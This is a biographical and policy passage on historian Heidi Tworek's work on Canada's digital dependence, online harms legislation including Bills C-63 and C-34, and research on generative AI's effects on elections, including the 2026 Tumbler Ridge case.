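By 2025 the infrastructure domain had become politically urgent in Canada, where shops were putting up "Canadian owned and operated" signs. Tworek and Wanless pointed out in *How to Confront Canada's Digital Dependence* (2025) that most of these shops would stop operating without American software. Microsoft and Google had 93 per cent of the Canadian market for office software, and US companies provided 60 per cent of cloud services. The federal government paid Microsoft nearly CAD 300 million in 2021–22. Canada had no social media network of its own, although two were in development.

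Tworek and Alicia Wanless, who directs the Information Environment Project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that losing access was a real possibility. They cited the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email in May 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on the court. In Europe, such worries had already led to the EuroStack initiative, a plan to build European cloud services, AI and platforms. Tworek and Wanless thought Canada could learn from EuroStack but should trace its own dependence through the four domains before deciding what to build.

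They also wanted the assessment to cover more than technology. Around 2.5 million Canadians have almost no local news, and an American hedge fund owns most of Postmedia, one of the country's biggest newspaper groups. In a 2023 survey, 19 per cent of Canadians had only basic literacy skills. Even if a country owned all its servers, its citizens could still be easy to mislead. The article's most practical example is immigrant communities that have no local news in their preferred language and so rely on other sources, which may include foreign governments. Funding multilingual local media could close that gap without new digital infrastructure.

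Tworek's history of German news agencies is a reason to take this order of work seriously, because German elites had invested in wireless partly in response to British plots they had imagined. Market shares show how much Canada would lose if American companies cut it off, but not how likely that is, and the case of one prosecutor's email account is thin evidence about the risk to a whole country. The article's discussion of social media is less careful, calling a public Canadian alternative "comparatively cheap" without giving a price. The greater difficulty would be persuading people to leave the networks their friends already use.

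### Organisations, journals and honours

Tworek co-founded the Global Platform Governance Research Network, which connects scholars in the field, and Digital Action, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns for democratic rights online. She also joined an expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies, which the federal public safety department had asked to find ways of reducing digital risks to the public while respecting privacy and human rights.

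She has continued to work as a historian throughout. She has co-edited the *Journal of Global History* since April 2019 and is an associate editor of *Business History*. *Worldmaking Projects and the Infrastructural Nexus*, edited with Mathias Albert and Tobias Werron, is her second edited book from 2026 and her fifth co-edited volume. She has also applied the history of communication in studies with animal welfare scientists, which examine how people have discussed the breeding and gene editing of farm animals, including cattle.

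According to the Royal Society of Canada's entry *Prof. Heidi Tworek*, Tworek joined its College of New Scholars in 2024 and will be a member until 2031. In *Professor Heidi Tworek Elected to Royal Society of Canada*, from UBC's School of Public Policy and Global Affairs, she called the invitation "a recognition of the importance of interdisciplinarity". Britain's Royal Historical Society made her a lifetime fellow in 2025. She remains a senior fellow at CIGI and a non-resident fellow of the Canadian Global Affairs Institute. The German Marshall Fund now lists her as a former fellow.

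## Online safety law and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

Tworek's advice has come closest to legislation in Canada. The federal government has been trying since 2021 to pass a law on online harms, its term for content and conduct such as child sexual exploitation, incitement to violence and hate. Critics of the first proposal warned of censorship and a "surveillance state". The government scrapped it and asked a panel of experts to help it start again.

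### The 2022 advisory group and Bill C-63

On 30 March 2022 the Government of Canada (2022) named Tworek to a twelve-member expert advisory group on online safety. Most of the others were academics too, and a few came from organisations that work against hate groups or child abuse. The group was asked to advise on a legal framework for harmful content and held nine workshops that spring. The government published summaries of the workshops without saying who had held which view, so they do not show where Tworek stood on the points that divided the group.

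Patriquin (2022) reported in *Online-harms advisory panel's report reveals a struggle to define the problem* that the experts agreed on many points. They agreed that the law should cover a broad range of services, give equal weight to managing risk and protecting human rights, and create a regulator with the power to audit companies and fine them. They wanted platforms to have an internal appeals process and victims to have an independent ombudsperson. They were extremely cautious about defining disinformation in law, because a definition would make the government the judge of what is true. Tworek had criticised Singapore's law on online falsehoods in 2019 for giving the authorities that role.

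The experts disagreed about whether the law should cover private messages, whether platforms should be liable for what users post, and whether an outside body should review moderation decisions. Some wanted companies to help write the codes of practice, while others did not trust them to take part in decisions about safety. Tworek's social media councils had depended on companies taking part. The experts also disagreed about whether platforms should have to report to the police everything they flag, a question that a mass shooting made much more urgent four years later. Some argued that broad reporting duties would push companies to monitor their users automatically, which would reduce privacy.

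The Canadian government introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, on 26 February 2024. The bill dealt with the sexual exploitation of children and with material that incites hatred, extremism or violence. It contained nothing about AI chatbots. It died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, which ended all unfinished government bills.

### Research on generative AI and elections

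While C-63 was before Parliament, Tworek and her colleagues at UBC were studying generative AI, which the bill left out. In August 2024 McKay, Tenove, Tworek and three co-authors published *Harmful Hallucinations*, which examined how generative AI was affecting elections in a year that some had predicted would be dominated by deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people). They listed what elections need to be democratic, such as reliable information, mutual respect and effective representation, and asked how AI could help or damage each. They then looked at recent misuse in France, India, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

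The report identified three harms. AI makes deception easier, for example by imitating a politician's voice. It pollutes the information that voters rely on, through chatbots that confidently give wrong answers and masses of low-quality text. It also intensifies harassment, especially through fake sexual images of candidates. In the UBC School of Public Policy and Global Affairs' *Protecting elections in the age of generative AI*, Tenove compared two of the voice cases. In New Hampshire, investigators soon identified who had cloned President Joe Biden's voice, and charges and fines followed. In Slovakia, nobody has established who made a fake recording of a party leader that appeared on the eve of the 2023 election. Tenove thought the Slovak outcome was more typical.

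McKay and colleagues concluded that almost all of these uses extended existing techniques and that the risks were manageable. They recommended that laws target particular kinds of harmful content, whether or not AI produced it. They also warned officials not to exaggerate the danger, because alarm can make people doubt an election or decide not to vote. But they did not think companies' voluntary promises were enough, and called for state regulation.

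Tworek took these findings to the House of Commons ethics committee later in 2024. She told members that generative AI was "pervasive, but not necessarily persuasive" (her opening statement is on openparliament.ca). She said that foreign interference in elections has a long history, noting that the United States feared French interference as early as 1796 and that the two Cold War superpowers intervened in about 11 per cent of national executive elections worldwide. She also said that much disinformation exists to make money, and suggested an international task force to cut off that income, drawing on the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate against money laundering.

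"Not necessarily persuasive" is a fair summary of the 2024 report. However, case studies can show that people used AI in an election and what they used it for, but cannot measure how many votes it changed. The phrase therefore means that nobody had shown a large effect, which is a weaker claim than that there was none.

Later reviews of the 2024 elections support her. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that the predicted effects had not occurred and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. But *Regulating AI Persuasion*, a brief from the Montreal AI institute Mila, describes large-scale experiments, including one on Canada's 2025 federal election, in which conversations with a chatbot influenced how people meant to vote. According to the brief, there was no empirical evidence of this until recently.

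The two sets of findings are about different things. A deepfake shows everyone the same message, while a chatbot can answer each voter's objections. People in an experiment have also already agreed to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to do so. Tworek's finding still holds for the content that circulated in 2024, but it is a poor guide to elections in which many voters choose to ask chatbots about politics. The three harms also leave out chatbots that win people over with accurate but one-sided arguments, which do not clearly deceive, pollute or harass anyone.

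Her more recent work is less reassuring. In April 2026, Tenove, McKay and Tworek wrote in *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections* that AI had not yet decisively changed an election result, but that experiments and real cases suggested it would be a major challenge for democracy. Evidence on pollution has also grown. In *House of Commons Testimony*, published by the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions, Tenove cited tests by the British think tank Demos during the Scottish Parliament election, in which 34 per cent of AI answers contained factual errors, including wrong dates and invented candidates.

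Between the two publications, Tworek and Tenove tested possible responses in a tabletop exercise, a simulated crisis that participants talk through under time pressure. *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the two sessions, held in Vancouver on 10 September 2025. Participants played officials, technology companies, civil society groups, academics and "nefarious influencers" in the fictional country of Cascadia, whose election agency had just gained the power to order posts taken down. They first faced sexualised deepfakes of candidates, which few people had seen. Then, on the eve of the vote, a streamer urged followers to use AI to spread claims that the ballot-counting machines were defective. Both groups thought the second threat was worse because of its timing and because it attacked trust in the count.

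Surveys of 14 people in one session and 13 in the other found that opinions changed little. The average rating of AI's risk to elections rose from 3.9 to 4.0 out of 5. Support for takedown powers rose from 3.8 to 4.1 in one session and from 3.4 to 3.5 in the other. The overall averages published for this question and for one about the role of academics appear to have been swapped, since the average given for takedown powers is higher than either session's score. Shifts this small among 27 people can't be generalized to wider opinion. The discussions were more useful because participants saw how a response could itself do harm. One group of academics, for example, worried that exposing a harmful post would bring it a larger audience.

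In their April 2026 article in *Canadian Public Policy*, Tenove, McKay and Tworek asked which responses Canada might actually adopt. They used a "multiple-streams" framework, which holds that governments act when a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. They sorted the solutions into three kinds: disclosure rules, bans and takedowns of particular content, and comprehensive regulation of AI systems. They thought some measures of the first two kinds were feasible soon, but comprehensive regulation was unlikely without a significant change in the political context. By the time the article came out, events in British Columbia had begun to change that context.

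### Tumbler Ridge and the group's return

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The company banned her account but did not tell the police. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI disclosed only after the shooting.

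The AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Osman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* that the company wrote to ministers on 26 February, saying it would have referred the account to the police under its new rules. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort" and said companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds.

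Tworek told Osman that the tragedy was terrible but predictable. She said generative AI was "accelerating problems that we already saw in the social media space", which made it more urgent to give platforms a duty to act responsibly. Such a duty would require online services to assess and reduce the risks they create. The point about acceleration comes from the 2024 report and applies well to deepfakes and harassment, but less well to Tumbler Ridge, where the warning signs were in private conversations with a chatbot and there was no post for other users to see or report. A general duty to reduce risk would also not establish when a company must call the police, which the advisory group had disagreed about in 2022.

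On the day of OpenAI's letter, the heritage department asked the group for advice again. *Feds reconvene Trudeau-era online harms panel amid chatbot fears* (Patriquin, 2026) quoted the department's request, which mentioned age restrictions for social media and the emerging risks of AI. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the group's return on 12 March, with eleven of the original twelve members, including Tworek. The government wanted advice on a limited set of newer issues, including chatbots and AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner). The group met until May.

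In an interview with the Royal Society of Canada, Tworek gave three reasons for joining the group. She sees summarising research for policymakers as part of a professor's job, particularly where the research contradicts popular assumptions. She wanted the group to draw on the experience of places that had regulated earlier, such as the European Union and Australia. As its only trained historian, she also wanted to keep it from treating social media and generative AI as unprecedented. She thought the hardest problems were "future-proofing" a law while technology changes quickly, and enforcing it after it passed.

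Another member, the law professor Vivek Krishnamurthy, gave an example of the first problem in a Canadian Press story carried by CJME in April. AI functions are spreading from chatbots into ordinary software, so a law written for chatbots might not apply when the AI features in Microsoft Word go wrong. Three other members, Emily Laidlaw, Taylor Owen and Lianna McDonald, said the new law should cover chatbots.

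They disagreed more about age limits. McDonald, who runs the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supported delaying children's access to social media. Owen suggested a temporary restriction that would end for each company once a regulator existed and the company complied with its rules. Laidlaw could accept careful limits for much younger children but saw a big difference between excluding those under 13 and those under 16. Krishnamurthy opposed an age limit and wanted to regulate harmful design for everyone. The story does not quote Tworek. In the Royal Society interview, she listed bans for children among the topics the group had discussed, without supporting or opposing them.

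### What Bill C-34 would do

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. UBC News' *UBC experts on the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists Tworek as a member of the bill's expert advisory group. She stressed in the interview that the group gives advice and does not draft bills, so her membership is not evidence that any clause came from her. The bill's age rule resembles Owen's suggestion, but the same caution applies to him.

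The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* summarises the bill, which lists seven kinds of harmful content: intimate images shared without consent, child sexual abuse, content that induces children to harm themselves, the bullying of children, incitement to hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism or violent extremism. Social media services would have to reduce the risk that users see any of it, label synthetic content, and offer tools for flagging and blocking. They would have to make only the first two kinds inaccessible. For the rest, including hate, the bill regulates how companies manage risk and leaves decisions about individual posts to them.

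Chatbot services would have their own version of the duty to act responsibly, which would require them to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and to take emergency measures in a crisis. The government's summary does not specify these measures, so it is unclear whether a company in OpenAI's position would have to call the police. Both chatbot and social media companies would have to design their services to be safer for children and publish "digital safety plans" explaining how they meet their obligations.

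Under the age rule, children under 16 could not hold social media accounts. A service could win an exemption by showing it has sufficient safeguards for children. A new Digital Safety Commission would decide on exemptions, audit companies, issue orders and impose penalties. It would also hear complaints about content that services must make inaccessible. The commission would have three to five commissioners, according to the Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained*. EMARKETER's *Canada joins a global wave of social media limits for under-16 users* puts the maximum penalty at 3 per cent of global revenue or CAD 10 million.

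The bill deals more directly with harassment than with the other harms in Tworek's election research, since it covers sexual deepfakes. Labels on synthetic content may help a little against deception. False claims about how or when to vote are not among the seven categories, and the government has dealt with them in a separate election bill, C-25. Tenove told MPs in May that C-25 was worth passing quickly but resembled a "security patch", and that broader AI and platform regulation would still be needed.

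### The dispute over the bill

Supporters argue that voluntary measures have failed. The government notes that one in four Canadians aged 12 to 17 reports having been cyberbullied. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Get Involved* reports that luring cases sent to its tip line were 300 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2020. This figure may overstate the growth in luring, since reports can also rise when more people know where to send them. *The Safe Social Media Act Is Here. Canada Must Get This Done*, from the Toronto policy institute The Dais, calls the framework long overdue. The blogger howardalaw (2026), in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, adds that without public regulation, parents can only sue technology companies after their children have been harmed.

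The main critics accept much of this. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the Commons heritage committee on 1 December that the duties to act responsibly and protect children were a strong foundation. But Geist wanted the age rule removed. Many Australian children are getting around a similar ban, and France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a comparable law in August 2026, partly because it gave parents no say. The rule would require everyone, including adults, to prove their age, and face scans cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

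The digital rights group OpenMedia also wants the age limits dropped. Its executive director, Matt Hatfield, testified on 17 November. Schuler summarised the argument in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, citing studies which found that 70 to 85 per cent of Australians under 16 are still on social media. That is strong evidence that a ban does not keep most children off social media. The figures also cast doubt on the second purpose of Canada's rule, which is to make companies improve their services to win young users back, because a company that keeps most of its young users anyway has less reason to seek an exemption.

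Schuler also writes that the government's expert panel never recommended age limits. McDonald and Owen had each publicly supported some form of restriction, though the panel as a whole may not have. The government had not yet published the summaries of the 2026 sessions when it described the bill.

Even supporters of the exemption worry about timing. In *Canada's Social Media Bill Is Better Than a Ban* (2026), ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, considers the exemption the most important part of the bill and the part most likely to be wasted. The age rule could take effect before the Commission is ready to exempt anyone. Laidlaw, who had called the rule a "middle-of-the-road approach" in The Tyee's *How Age Restricting Social Media May Play Out* (2026), advised the committee to delay it until the Commission can assess safety plans. Geist would go further and write the safety standards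 into the law, restricting young users' access only on platforms that fail them. Either change would give companies a clearer incentive than the bill's current sequence does.

Geist's second complaint conflicts with Tworek's concern with future-proofing. He counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission, including which platforms the law covers and what safeguards would earn an exemption. A law with fewer details can adapt to new technology, but Parliament votes without knowing what the rules will be, and a later government can change many of them without a new law. Tworek described this risk in her essay on Weimar radio. The risk is smaller here because the bill gives the state no general power to dictate content, but it makes the regulator's independence more important. Hatfield told the committee that the Commission would have less structural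 independence than Canada's privacy commissioner, and asked for MPs of all parties to vet the nominees.

OpenMedia also fears that companies will try to make users safe by deleting lawful speech, and wants each safety plan to assess its effects on expression and privacy. The removal figures published under Germany's NetzDG were not enough to determine whether companies were deleting lawful speech. Requiring companies to assess effects on expression would give researchers and the Commission more to check.

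Advocacy groups have been prominent on both sides of this debate, and in September 2026 Tworek published an article on technology companies' funding of civil society organisations. This funding matters for her own proposals, which since 2018 have relied on civil society as a counterweight to companies and governments. A group that sits on a council or testifies at a committee hearing is a weaker safeguard if a company funds it, so legislators need to know who funds their witnesses.

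Published accounts of the heritage committee's hearings name Laidlaw and Owen among the witnesses, but not Tworek. Her known appearance before MPs in 2026 came earlier, on 23 April, when she told the procedure and House affairs committee how online harassment and generative AI could affect civic resilience. As of 5 December 2026, C-34 was still a bill, and the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year. The culture minister, Marc Miller, has said he is open to changes. The Liberals have a majority, so the opposition cannot pass any amendments without government support.
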